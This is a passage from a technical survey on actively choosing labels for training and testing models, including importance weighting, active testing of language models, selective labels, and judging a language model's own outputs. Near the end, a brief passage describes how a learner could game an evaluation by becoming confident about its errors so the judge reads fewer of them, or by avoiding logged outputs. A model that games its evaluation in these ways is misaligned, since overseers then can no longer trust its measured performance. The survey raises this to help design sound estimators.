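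A third possible explanation is that the effect of the weights fades during training. In that case the weights should make no difference, so fading cannot explain why some networks become worse. It also may not apply fully to the MNIST experiments, because Farquhar and colleagues stopped training early and used a method that keeps the parameters close to a prior distribution, much as an L2 penalty does. Byrd and Lipton found that weights retain some influence under these conditions. Their results concern classification, so they do not cover the regression tasks of Murray and colleagues.

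Neither Farquhar and colleagues nor Murray and colleagues measured the bias and variance of the trained networks' predictions separately, which would be the most direct way to choose between their explanations. This would require training many networks with and without weights on independently chosen labelled sets, then comparing how far their average prediction is from the truth and how much the individual predictions differ. If LURE made the networks worse without changing the variance, the variance explanation would be wrong.

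The size of the effect also depends on the kind of network. Farquhar compared two approximations to a Bayesian network and found that the weights clearly hurt the radial approximation, which the main MNIST experiment used, but had little effect on Monte Carlo dropout. On MNIST, the radial network did slightly better than dropout without the weights and noticeably worse with them. On FashionMNIST, it did better either way. When researchers use active learning to compare two methods, the result can therefore depend on whether they correct the bias, even though the correction does not change how well either method approximates the Bayesian answer.

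## Can actively chosen labels still measure how good a model is?

Importance weights are easier to justify for testing a finished model on new points than for training one. The model stays fixed while the labels arrive, so no overfitting bias offsets the sampling bias. The evaluator therefore wants an unbiased estimate, and the remaining problem is keeping its variance low.

Test labels are also expensive, but research on active learning usually counts only the training labels and scores the trained model on a large test set that is already labelled. A team that cannot afford 10,000 training labels cannot afford a test set of that size either.

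### Choosing test points by their expected loss

Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, proposed a way to spend a small test budget on the points that matter most. The evaluator has a trained target model and a pool of unlabelled test points, and proceeds as follows:

1. Train a surrogate, a second model that gives a probability for each possible label of a point.
2. For every unlabelled point, use these probabilities to compute the target model's expected loss.
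3. Draw a point with probability proportional to its expected loss, with a floor under the smallest probabilities.
4. Buy the label, and record the target model's loss and the point's LURE weight.
5. Retrain the surrogate with the new label if this is affordable, and return to step 2.

The final estimate is the LURE weighted average. With squared-error loss, the expected loss in step 2 is the squared difference between the two models' predictions plus the surrogate's variance. For example, if the target model predicts 10 and the surrogate predicts 13 with a variance of 4, the expected loss is 9 + 4 = 13.

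This rule favours some points that an active learner should avoid. A learner gains little from points whose labels are nearly random, but these points add to the model's loss, so an evaluator needs to sample them. When Kossen and colleagues chose test points with BALD, the disagreement score from active learning, their estimates were worse than when they used a simple measure of total uncertainty.

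The surrogate also has to make different mistakes from the target model. Kossen and colleagues trained a standard image network on only 250 pictures of clothing, then used the network's uncertainty to choose test points. This did worse than random sampling because the network gave high confidence to many of its wrong predictions. The best surrogate in that experiment was a random forest, which averages many decision trees and takes less computation to train than the network.

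For networks trained on 50,000 images, with an ensemble of similar networks as the surrogate, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on clothing images and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it needed about half as many.

Expected loss is not always the best score for choosing which points to label, and it differs most from the best score when the goal is to measure accuracy. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of a mistake on each point in one tenth of a very large pool and a 2% chance on each of the rest, so its true error is 5.8%. A random sample of 100 labels estimates this error with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points. Sampling in proportion to expected loss takes about 69 of the 100 labels from the hard tenth, but the standard deviation is still 2.3 points, because mistakes on easy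 points are now rare in the sample and each one has a weight of 2.9.

*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* derives a better score, the square root of the expected squared loss, which for accuracy is the square root of the chance of a mistake. In the example, this score sends 33 queries to the hard points, gives a mistake on an easy point a weight of 1.3, and lowers the standard deviation to 1.8 points. A random sample would need about 166 labels to match that. Kossen and colleagues did report savings for accuracy on CIFAR-10 using expected loss. One possible reason is that their surrogate overstated the risk on easy points, which would have spread the queries more evenly.

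### Filling in the missing losses

*Active Surrogate Estimators* describes a method that drops LURE's weights, so a poor early surrogate does no lasting harm to the estimate. The method averages the surrogate's expected loss over the whole pool and uses the collected labels only to improve the surrogate. If the surrogate assigns a 90% probability to the label the target model predicted, that point adds 0.10 to the estimated number of mistakes, whether or not anyone has labelled it.

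The evaluator can then choose points by any rule, including a deterministic one. The method's own rule, XWED, favours points where plausible versions of the surrogate disagree about the label and the loss could be large. However, any error in the surrogate carries over directly into the estimate, which is no longer unbiased.

In one test, the target model had learned handwritten digits from 2,000 images that included no sevens, while the pool of 60,000 images contained sevens in normal numbers. With a regularly retrained surrogate, the method estimated the loss more accurately than LURE or random sampling. In some runs, LURE's error jumped when it drew an ambiguous or mislabelled image for which the surrogate had predicted a low loss.

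Another test used three collections of photographs and clothing images, with 50 test labels and a fixed surrogate. The estimate depended only on the surrogate's 40,000 training images, not on the test labels, yet it was more accurate than LURE's. However, the test images came from the same distribution as the training images. On the digits with the missing sevens, both methods did badly when the surrogate was not retrained. A team that knows its test data match its training data can rely on such an estimate, but an evaluation often has to check whether they match.

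### Combining predictions with weighted labels

Prediction-Powered Active Testing (PPAT, July 2026) uses model predictions for the whole pool without letting their errors bias the result. It takes the labels predicted by a strong existing model, called the proxy, and computes the loss the target model would have if those labels were true. Let ℓᵢ be the true loss on point i, ℓ̃ᵢ this proxy loss, and R̃ the average proxy loss over the pool. PPAT replaces each true loss with

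ℓᵢ − λ(ℓ̃ᵢ − R̃),

and then applies the LURE weights as usual. The bracket averages to zero over the pool, so the replacement leaves the pool's average loss unchanged for any fixed λ. Statisticians call such a term a control variate.

In the earlier three-point pool, A, B and C had losses of 0, 0 and 3, which average 1. Suppose the proxy losses are 0, 0.3 and 2.4, which average 0.9. With λ = 1, the adjusted losses are 0.9, 0.6 and 1.5. They still average 1 but are much closer together, so the estimate depends less on which points the evaluator draws. A perfect proxy would make all three equal to 1, so a single label would give the exact average.

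A poor proxy can increase the variance, and λ controls the proxy's influence. Setting λ to 0 gives plain LURE. If the true and proxy losses vary by similar amounts, λ = 1 reduces the variance when the correlation between LURE's estimate and the correction is above 0.5, and λ = ½ does so when it is above 0.25. The evaluator can also estimate λ from the labels as they arrive, which adds a small bias that shrinks as the sample grows. PPAT still uses a surrogate to choose the points, but it scores them using the adjusted loss instead of the raw loss.

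The main experiments covered four regression data sets (two on metabolic pathways, one on bicycle rentals and one on a smart home) and two image collections, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. In regression, the target model was trained on 250 points, and the proxy was TabPFN-2.5, a pretrained model for tables. In classification, the target was a linear classifier on features from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and the proxy was a larger version of CLIP. Each setting had 1,000 trials, with 500 labels per trial.

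Another comparison included the method from *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024), a related method for estimating any population quantity. It collects labels mainly where a model is uncertain and relies on the model's predictions where it is confident. Weighted corrections from the collected labels keep the confidence intervals valid even if the predictions are wrong. The table gives the median squared error after 500 labels, in millionths, on one regression and one image data set. The last column shows how often a 90% confidence interval contained the true loss.

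| Method | Metabolic pathways (Keggdirected) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10: intervals containing the true loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 410 | 1,300 | 83% |
| LURE | 14 | 2,500 | 68% |
| Active surrogate estimator | 32,000 | 2,600 | none available |
| Active statistical inference | 45 | 98 | 98% |
| PPAT, λ = 1 | 4.0 | 170 | 90% |
| PPAT, λ = ½ | 11 | 100 | 90% |
| PPAT, λ estimated | 4.8 | 120 | 89% |

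On CIFAR-10, a random sample would need roughly 4,000 of the 10,000 test images to match PPAT with λ = ½. Active statistical inference did equally well there, but its intervals were wider than 90% coverage required. On the pathway data, its error was about 11 times that of the best version of PPAT.

LURE had about twice the error of random sampling on CIFAR-10, where Kossen and colleagues had found a fourfold saving. The two experiments used different target models, and Kossen and colleagues' surrogate was an ensemble of networks like the target, while the surrogate here was a small Bayesian network that probably predicted the losses poorly. LURE is unbiased in both cases, but its 90% intervals contained the true loss only 68% of the time. Occasional large weights can make most runs look more precise than they are.

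The surrogate estimator's result on the pathway data also depended on the model that filled in the losses. With Bayesian linear regression, the estimator's error was about 80 times that of random sampling. With a random forest, it did better than random sampling on that data set but much worse on CIFAR-10.

In the main experiments, PPAT had lower error than the alternatives in nearly every setting. The surrogate estimator was sometimes better when there were very few labels, and PPAT with λ = 1 only matched random sampling on Tiny-ImageNet. Much of the gain does not require active selection. In a separate comparison on four data sets, random sampling with the proxy correction beat both plain random sampling and LURE every time, though full PPAT did better. Treating the proxy's labels as true was worse than PPAT on both data sets tested.

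All of these methods depend on how well a model's uncertainty predicts its errors. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) reports that poor uncertainty scores can make active inference noisy and its intervals wide. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) addresses this by learning the labelling rule from the data. It picks the lowest-variance rule from a class of smooth rules, so the raw uncertainty scores no longer set the query probabilities directly. One of its applications estimates how breast cancer subtypes differ between demographic groups, using a model that predicts the subtype from tissue images.

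### Testing language models with fewer labels

Retraining a surrogate after every label is too slow for large language models. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) instead used a fixed language model as the surrogate, with a few randomly chosen labelled examples in its prompt. The surrogate could be much smaller than the model being tested. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 worked well for testing the 70-billion-parameter version.

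On four text classification tasks, Berrada and colleagues found that LURE with these surrogates typically reduced squared estimation error by 25% to 50% compared with random sampling, with a median of 32%. Squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, so at the median LURE would need about a third fewer labels for the same error. The surrogate estimator was less reliable here because it took its losses directly from a fixed, rather crude surrogate.

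The method failed in one case, when the larger surrogate guided a test of the larger model on film review sentiment. Berrada and colleagues found that 75% of the 45 examples on which the larger model had the highest loss were labelled wrongly. The method worked again once they removed the examples with high loss. The smaller surrogate had worked despite the wrong labels. An evaluator who cannot trust the source of labels may therefore do better with a weaker surrogate or with random sampling.

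Someone running a single test also needs to know how far off the estimate might be. Berrada and colleagues resampled the weighted losses from one run to compute 95% intervals, which contained the true error 88% of the time. The resampling has no theoretical guarantee, because it treats losses from an adaptive sample as if they were independent.

These tasks had a fixed list of possible answers, whereas *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models that write free text before answering. Liu and colleagues first adapted LURE by averaging the surrogate's uncertainty over the words it generated, but this did not beat random sampling on any of four benchmarks. Two answers with the same meaning can use different words, so uncertainty about words is a poor guide to uncertainty about answers. Measuring uncertainty over meanings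 did not help LURE either. They conclude that the weights caused the failure, because the surrogate often assigned a low query probability to questions that were hard for the target.

Their replacement samples at random within groups, as hierarchical sampling does:

1. Generate ten answers to each question with a smaller model, and measure how much the answers differ in meaning.
2. Divide the questions into five groups by this measure. Questions on which all ten answers agree form their own group.
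3. Give each group a share of the labels proportional to its size times √(p(1 − p)) + 0.75, where p is the average share of the ten answers that agree with the most common one.
4. Label random questions within each group, and average the groups' losses according to their size.

Steps 3 and 4 follow the statistician Jerzy Neyman's result that the best allocation gives more labels to groups that are larger or whose losses vary more. That variation is unknown, so √(p(1 − p)) stands in for it. This quantity ranges from 0 to 0.5, so the score ranges from 0.75 to 1.25 and, apart from rounding, no question's weight can be more than 5/3 times another's. This keeps the weights from becoming very large, as they can in LURE, but it also limits how many labels the method can save.

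The table shows how many labels each method needed to reach the same squared error. The surrogates were smaller models from the same family as the target.

| Benchmark | Target model | Random sampling | Liu and colleagues' method | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (academic subjects) | Qwen-3.5 9B | 200 | 144 | 28.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder reasoning) | Qwen-3.5 4B | 340 | 266 | 21.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | GPT-5.4 | 30 | 22 | 26.7% |
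| MMBench (images and text) | Qwen-3-VL 4B | 80 | 68 | 15.0% |

The average saving is 22.9%. On MMLU-Redux, with a smaller surrogate, the method cut the squared error by 16% on average, and knowing the true variation within every group would have cut it by 17%. A better guess at the variation would therefore add little, and further gains would have to come from better groups. Such small tests are also imprecise. If a model answers 80% of the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond correctly, 30 random labels estimate this accuracy with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, and 22 well-chosen labels are no more precise.

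Liu and colleagues used only benchmarks whose answers a program can check. They have not shown that the method works for open-ended text, where graders may disagree and noise in the grades could hide the gain.

### When nobody recorded the query probabilities

All the unbiased methods above need known query probabilities, but many labelled sets were chosen by a process nobody recorded or by a rule that always took the top-ranked points. The evaluator can then only estimate the weights afterwards, by comparing the distribution of the labelled points with that of the whole pool.

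Naranjo-Alcazar, Mesaros and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems*, tried this with a network that recognises 15 kinds of place from ten-second recordings. They had labels for all 1,620 test recordings, so they could compare each estimate with the true accuracy. They described each recording by 100 numbers from inside the network and estimated the weights in three ways:

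- Logistic regression learned to tell the whole pool from the labelled set. A labelled recording to which it gives an 80% chance of coming from the pool gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4.
- Kernel density estimation computed how crowded the pool and the labelled set are around each recording, and took the ratio. This was unstable with 100 numbers, so they first compressed them to eight.
- Nearest neighbours compared a recording's average distance to its closest labelled recordings with its distance to its closest neighbours in the pool.

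They built labelled sets of 50 to 1,550 recordings with five selection rules and repeated each experiment 500 times. The results differed sharply between the rules:

| Selection rule | Accuracy without weights | Effect of the estimated weights |
|---|---|---|
| Random | right on average, but variable | kernel and neighbour weights made it slightly too high for small sets |
| Points far from those already chosen (two versions) | too low | logistic regression came close to the truth, the other two corrected part of the error |
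| One central point from each cluster | biased | logistic regression overshot badly, the other two stayed close to the truth |
| Most uncertain points | biased | none of the three removed the bias |

The results of Naranjo-Alcazar and colleagues do not support their conclusion that weighting gives more realistic estimates consistently. Logistic regression was the best of the three under one kind of selection and the worst under another. A team would need the true accuracy to know which was right in a given case, and that is what it is trying to estimate.

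Uncertainty sampling probably fails here because it misses some groups of recordings. It always picks the recordings the network is least certain about, so it collects no labels where the network is confident.

A fresh random sample avoids the problem. In a pool of this size, 200 random labels would estimate an accuracy of 70% with a standard deviation of about 3 points. Results from random sampling vary so much between runs that Naranjo-Alcazar and colleagues call it highly unreliable, but that variation has a known size and shrinks as the sample grows. A poorly estimated weight leaves a bias of unknown size that a larger sample doesn't reduce, and a team may not notice it.

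## What changes when a learner chooses which of its own outputs are judged?

An active learner chooses which existing recordings or news stories get a label. A language model trained on feedback also writes the texts to be judged, and its confidence may then determine which of them the judge sees. The data therefore go through several selections before judging, and each selection needs its own importance weight.

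### Three selections and their weights

The judge scores an output y to a prompt x only if all of the following happen:

- Someone sends the prompt. In the log, x turns up with frequency A(x), while in the use the team cares about its frequency is P(x). The weight is P(x)/A(x).
- The learner answers the prompt with y. Today's learner does this with probability π₀(y|x), and the learner that the team wants to assess does it with probability π(y|x). The weight is π(y|x)/π₀(y|x).
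- The output goes to the judge, with probability s(x, y). The weight is 1/s(x, y).

Suppose 60% of testers' prompts are about programming, but only 20% of ordinary users' prompts are. Each programming prompt in the testers' log then gets a weight of 1/3, and every other prompt gets a weight of 2.

The full weight w(x, y) is the product of the three ratios. If the learner produced n outputs and Sᵢ is 1 when the judge saw output i and 0 otherwise, the estimated loss is

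(1/n) Σ Sᵢ · w(xᵢ, yᵢ) · ℓᵢ.

The probability that an output is generated and then judged is A × π₀ × s. Multiplying this by the weight w gives P × π, the output's probability under the target distribution, so the weighted estimate is unbiased for the same reason as in stream-based active learning.

The team chooses the target distribution, which the numerators define. To monitor the current learner, the team sets π equal to π₀, which makes the second ratio 1. During training, the team wants to know how well a changed learner would do, so the target is that learner's output distribution. Each candidate learner therefore needs different weights.

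### An example with 10,000 outputs

Suppose the prompts are representative and the learner has produced 10,000 outputs. It is confident about 9,500 of them and uncertain about the other 500. The judge reads every uncertain output and a random 2% of the confident ones.

| Group | Outputs | Error rate | Errors | Outputs judged | Errors found | Weight | Errors found × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
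| Confident | 9,500 | 4% | 380 | 190 | 7.6 | 50 | 380 |
| Uncertain | 500 | 40% | 200 | 500 | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| All | 10,000 | 5.8% | 580 | 690 | 207.6 | | 580 |

Averaged over many runs, the estimated error rate is 207.6/690, or 30%, without weights. With weights it is 580/10,000, or 5.8%, which is the true rate. The number of confident errors that the judge finds typically varies by about 2.7 from run to run, and each has a weight of 50, so the weighted estimate has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points.

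A random sample of 690 outputs would have a standard error of only 0.9 points. Most of the outputs judged here are from the uncertain group, but most of the errors are in the confident group, which is 19 times as large. To measure only the error rate, the team would do best to send the judge about 610 confident outputs and 80 uncertain ones, for a standard error of 0.8 points. Judging mostly uncertain outputs is useful for collecting mistakes to learn from, since it finds about 208 errors, compared with about 40 in a random sample.

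If the judge reads no confident outputs, it finds 200 errors among the 500 outputs it reads and misses the other 380. No weight can recover the missed errors, as with any group that is never judged. From the judged outputs alone, the overall error rate could be anywhere from 2%, if every confident output is right, to 97%, if every one is wrong.

The weights also depend on whether the target is today's learner or the trained one. Suppose 5% of the learner's outputs are of a kind it is now uncertain about, and training would raise that share to 10% without changing the error rate within each kind. The uncertain outputs in the log then get an extra weight of 2 and the confident ones an extra weight of about 0.95. The weighted total is 400 + 360 errors, so the trained learner's error rate would be 7.6%, compared with 5.8% for today's learner.

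### When a decision determines who gets a label

Courts and banks had this problem long before language models. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of bail. Only for defendants whom the judge released do the records show whether they would return to court, so the defendants with known outcomes are not a random sample.

The contraction method makes use of the differences in leniency between bail judges. It starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judge released, say 90 out of 100. A model ranks these 90 by risk and detains the riskiest ten, which leaves 80 free, the same number that a stricter judge released out of 100. The outcomes of the model's 80 are known, so its failure rate can be compared with the stricter judge's, provided that the two judges received similar cases. The method works even if judges rely on facts missing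 from the data. But it can only test a model that is stricter than the most lenient judge, because nobody knows what the ten defendants whom that judge detained would have done.

*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same gap in small-loan decisions. If an officer granted a loan that an AI system would refuse, the repayment record shows which was right, but if the officer refused a loan that the system would grant, there is no record. The commentary explains results by Ben-Michael and colleagues on how much such data can reveal. Suppose that granting a bad loan and refusing a good one count equally as mistakes, and that 15% of all applicants are people whom the officers refused but the system would approve. For each of these applicants, either the system is wrong and the officer right, or the reverse. The difference between their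 mistake rates can therefore lie anywhere in a range 30 percentage points wide. A randomised trial of two groups of officers can narrow the range, because the groups reveal the outcomes of different applicants, but it doesn't remove the gap.

Weights usually fail on such data because some cases have no chance of being labeled. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that experts often find these cases easiest. They propose using the experts' decision as the true label for cases where experts almost never make the choice that reveals the outcome, and then weighting the remaining cases.

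They tried this on records from a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, where the outcome was known only for calls that staff decided to investigate. They used the first call about each of 47,305 children. The method made little difference, because staff were rarely almost certain to dismiss a call. In a partly simulated version with many confident dismissals, a model trained only on the observed outcomes generalised badly to the dismissed calls. This problem did not appear in tests on cases with known outcomes, only in tests that included the dismissed calls.

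The equivalent remedy for a learner that chooses which of its outputs are judged would be to accept its confident outputs as correct. In the example, this would add 380 wrong answers to the training data, labeled as correct. De-Arteaga and colleagues can defend their assumption when experienced professionals agree, but a learner's confidence in its own outputs is much weaker evidence that they are correct.

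The learner's case is easier than a bank's in one respect. A bank gets a label only by making the loan, so it has to take a risk to learn. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* analyses this trade-off and shows that, when all applicants look alike, the best rule is a threshold that gets stricter as labels accumulate. An unjudged output from a language model usually remains in a log, where a judge can read it later. A team can therefore keep s(x, y) above a minimum probability by judging some extra outputs.

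### Learning from a log of past outputs

A website that shows one advertisement can record whether the visitor clicked on it, but not whether they would have clicked on another. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, study how to train a new system from such logs, which they call logged bandit feedback. They describe the data as biased, because the outputs the old system chose most often are over-represented, and incomplete, because outputs it did not show have no feedback. They correct the bias by weighting the feedback on each output by π/π₀, the new system's probability of producing that output divided by the old system's, so the old system has to record the probability of each output it produces.

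The weighted loss is unbiased, but minimising it can favour a learner that the log gives no information about. Suppose losses run from 0 to 1, and a candidate learner would never produce any of the outputs in the log. All its weights are zero, so its estimated loss is 0, the best possible score. Swaminathan and Joachims prevent this by shifting the losses to run from −1 to 0, so that an output the candidate avoids still contributes 0, but 0 is now the worst score. The shift makes a difference because the weights seldom add up to the number of outputs, a weakness that also appeared in the survey estimates of Strief and Meeden.

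Large weights also make the loss estimate more variable. If the old learner gave an answer once in 1,000 times and the candidate would give it 20% of the time, each logged copy has a weight of 200. Swaminathan and Joachims cap the weights at a maximum M, which lowers the variance but adds bias. With M = 10, that answer would count for a twentieth of what it should. They also add a penalty for candidates whose estimated loss is very variable. This favours learners close to the old one, for which the log contains more evidence.

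None of this helps if the old learner never tried some outputs. Swaminathan and Joachims note that one can then construct cases in which learning remains suboptimal however long the log grows. This is the same problem as the missed group, except that the missing outputs were never in the log, so judging more of it wouldn't help.

*Semi-supervised Batch Learning From Logged Data* (2022) covers logs in which only some outputs received feedback. It adds a penalty on the distance between the new and old learners' output probabilities. Computing this penalty requires no feedback, so the unjudged outputs are of some use, although they don't show which answers were good.

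Other methods fill in the missing judgements with a pessimistic guess. In *Which Rewards Matter?*, Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025) study which situations, or states, to label with rewards when the budget covers only a few. The learning rule they use gives every unlabelled state a reward of zero or the lowest possible value. They found that the most useful labels lay on the best path or helped the learner get back to it after a mistake. Labelling states at random was surprisingly effective where rarely visited states mattered. The best outputs to judge for training may therefore differ from those that best measure the learner's performance.

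### Why averages drift downward

A learner that repeats whatever scored well creates a further bias. In *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) prove that if a rule tends to collect more data from options that look good so far, the average score of each option underestimates its true value. The proof also assumes that when the rule passes over an option, that option's past scores don't affect the choice among the others.

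For example, suppose a chatbot has two ways to begin an answer, and each pleases users half of the time. The chatbot tries each once, then uses whichever did better a third time, choosing opening 1 if they tie. It abandons opening 1 only if that opening failed and the other succeeded, which happens a quarter of the time, and the average for opening 1 then stays at 0. Otherwise it gets a second trial. Nie and colleagues give the bias of its average in this setting as

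−½ · μ₁(1 − μ₁)μ₂,

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the true success rates. With both at 50%, the bias is −6.25 points, so opening 1 appears to succeed 43.75% of the time on average. The bias for opening 2 is the same.

The bias arises because an option's early results affect how often it is tried again. A lucky start leads to more trials, which pull the average back towards the truth, while an unlucky start leads to fewer, so the low average remains. In simulations, always picking the current leader left a lasting bias even in the best option, because the learner could abandon it for good. A rule that also favoured less-tried options soon removed the bias from the best option but not from the others.

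Nie and colleagues show that the plain average is still biased when a rule usually picks the leader and sometimes picks at random. The random choices make importance weighting possible because they give every option a known, positive probability in each round. Nie and colleagues instead suggest correcting the bias with a separate held-out sample or a likelihood method that accounts for the selection.

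### Adding new judgements to an old log

A team with a skewed log can also collect more labels to fill its gaps. Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi (2018), in *Active Learning with Logged Data*, combine m logged points, each with a known probability Q₀(x) of having a label, with n new points that the learner queries with probability Q₁(x). Every labelled point, old or new, gets the weight

1/(m·Q₀(x) + n·Q₁(x)),

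which is one over the expected number of times that the two rounds together would label a point like x.

Suppose the same learner produces another 10,000 outputs. The judge has already read plenty of uncertain outputs, so this time it reads none of them and 5% of the confident ones, which is 475 outputs. An error on a confident output now counts for 1/(200 + 500) = 1/700, and an error on an uncertain one counts for 1/10,000. Over both rounds, the judge has found about 26.6 errors on confident outputs and 200 on uncertain ones, so the estimated error rate is 26.6/700 + 200/10,000 = 3.8% + 2% = 5.8%. The second round reduces the standard error from 1.4 points to about 0.7. Weighting the rounds separately by 1/Q₀ and 1/Q₁ would give 4.8%, because the second round's uncertain outputs would count as free of errors.

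Yan and colleagues prove that their learner is consistent and needs fewer new labels than one that uses the log only as a starting point. The learner skips points that the log already covers well. It also uses a fresh part of the data in each round, because nobody had proved that the combined estimate converges when the query rule keeps changing in response to the labels.

Rare kinds of logged output still produce large weights. Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi (2019), in *The Label Complexity of Active Learning from Observational Data*, drop every label whose weight exceeds a threshold, and raise the threshold as the log grows. In the example, with 1,000 candidate classifiers and a 5% risk of failure, their rule keeps the confident outputs, whose weight is 50. If the log held fewer than about 1,040 outputs, the rule would drop all the confident ones, and the confident errors would be missing again.

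### Too many outputs to cover

A classifier chooses among a few labels, but a language model can answer a prompt in more ways than any log could hold. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word pieces that make it up. If training raises the probability of each token in a 200-token answer by 5%, the answer's weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, and if training lowers each by 5%, the weight is about 0.00004. Small changes to a model can therefore make the estimate depend mostly on a few logged answers.

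A language model normally gives every sequence of tokens some probability above zero, so it meets the formal requirement for weighting. But this helps little when most good answers have a negligible chance of appearing in the log. Swaminathan and Joachims note that the quality of the log depends on how well the learner explores outputs with low losses, so spreading its outputs more widely does not always produce a better log.

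In practice, a team has to assume that similar answers deserve similar scores, for example by training a model to predict the judge's scores. This extrapolation can be wrong where there are no labels. The weight for reaching the judge does not have this problem, because the team sets s(x, y) itself and can keep it above a floor. The team can therefore at least measure today's learner reliably.

### A target that moves with training

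In ordinary active learning, the population stays the same as the classifier changes, but when a learner's own outputs are the data, each round of training changes the population. Outputs logged from last month's model need new importance ratios for this month's model, and these ratios become more uneven as the two models diverge. The prompts may also change if people stop asking questions that the model used to answer badly.

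Because training changes the learner's outputs, judging only some of them can also make progress look larger than it is. Suppose the judge reads only the uncertain outputs, which are 5% of the total, and training on its corrections lowers their error rate from 40% to 10%. If the error rate of the confident outputs stays at 4%, the overall rate falls from 5.8% to 4.3%. Errors fall by three-quarters among the judged outputs but by about a quarter overall.

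Sampling fresh outputs from the current learner avoids the ratio π/π₀, but requires new judgements each time. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020) includes a penalty for each judgement in the learner's objective. At each step, an agent chooses an action and whether to observe the reward for that action, the only reward it can see. It tries to maximise its total reward minus the penalties for observing, so estimating every reward accurately is useful only if it would improve the agent's later choices.

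### Selection by the learner's own confidence

Sending uncertain outputs to the judge is efficient if the learner is uncertain about the outputs that are most useful to judge, and this varies between tasks. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) tested a related use of confidence, in which a judge model passed the roughly 10% of cases it was least confident about to another model. On one benchmark this raised performance from 89.57% to 92.73%, compared with 90.22% when random cases were passed on. On two other tasks, the best gains were under one percentage point.

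A model's confidence can also say almost nothing about where its errors are. On a hard multilingual benchmark in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026), a small model's most confident answers still had high error rates, and its confidence barely predicted which mistakes a larger model would correct. When *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) asked models to predict their own refusals, GPT-5.2 made 80% of its wrong predictions at the highest level of confidence, so a judge that read only low-confidence outputs would have missed at least that share of the errors.

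Training can also change the learner's confidence. Suppose it makes the learner confident about half of the 500 uncertain outputs without correcting any of them. If the judge reads only uncertain outputs, it finds 100 errors instead of 200, although the total is still 580. A learner rewarded for having fewer errors found could improve its score this way without improving its answers. Similarly, a candidate evaluated on logged data can score well by avoiding every output in the log. If every output had at least a 2% chance of being judged and the results were weighted correctly, the estimated total would still average 580 errors.

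Sometimes users decide which outputs get a rating. Suppose 5.8% of the learner's 10,000 answers are bad, and users rate 1% of the good answers and 5% of the bad ones. They then rate about 94 good answers and 29 bad ones, which suggests an error rate of 24%. Weights based on the prompt or the topic cannot correct this, because the chance of a rating depends on the quality that the rating is supposed to measure. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) models the chance of a rating and the quality of the answer together, using rough prior knowledge such as how often thumbs-up ratings arrive. In simulations on public data, this method estimated the true average quality to within 4 to 13 percentage points, which is a large margin for a learner with a 5.8% error rate.

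### Judges whose errors depend on the output

Importance weights correct for how outputs are selected for judging, but not for the judge's mistakes. Suppose the judge catches every error in the uncertain outputs but only half of those in the confident ones, because confident answers read more convincingly. The weighted total is 200 + 190 = 390 errors, and the estimated error rate converges to 3.9%. More judgements reduce the variance of this estimate but not its bias.

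A judge that missed the same share of errors everywhere would lower every learner's estimated error rate by the same factor, so the ranking of learners would not change. The ranking can change when the share missed depends on the output. If the judge caught confident errors half as often as uncertain ones, a learner that turned its uncertain errors into confident ones would halve the number of those errors that the judge caught, and no choice of weights would reveal this.

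Labels with this flaw are common outside machine learning. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* discusses risk scores that use arrests as a stand-in for crime. Arrests depend partly on where the police patrol, so the same conduct leads to arrest more often in some neighbourhoods than in others. Adding a person's neighbourhood to a model may therefore improve its predictions of arrests while making its predictions of crime less accurate.

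The judgements alone do not reveal the problem. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* says that biased labels are "fundamentally unobservable from purely observational data", because a difference between groups could be real or come from the labelling. Detecting the bias usually takes domain experts, a dedicated experiment or a closer check of some records. In the 10,000-output example, an expert could recheck a random half of the 190 confident outputs that the judge read. Each would carry a weight of 100 instead of 50, so the check would be noisy, but it would measure the errors the judge missed.

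## What have experiments on feedback for language models found?

Developers usually collect feedback on language models as comparisons: the judge reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A common training recipe then has three stages:

1. Fine-tune a pretrained model on example answers. This gives the starting model.
2. Sample pairs of answers from the starting model, have the judge compare them, and train a reward model, which gives each answer a single number.
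3. Use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers get higher rewards. A penalty discourages it from moving far from the starting model.

The reward model learns from comparisons through a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model. If r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, the predicted chance that the judge prefers y₁ to y₂ is

σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

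A difference of 2 in reward gives a predicted chance of 88% that the judge prefers the answer with the higher reward. The training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the judge's actual choice, so it is 0.13 if the judge prefers that answer and 2.13 if not. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not train a separate reward model. It uses the language model itself as the reward model, and an answer's reward rises as the answer becomes more likely than it was under the starting model.

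Two of the selections described in the previous section can skew these comparisons. A selection rule may determine which pairs the judge reads, and training changes the language model after the judge has read them.

### Choosing pairs by the information they carry

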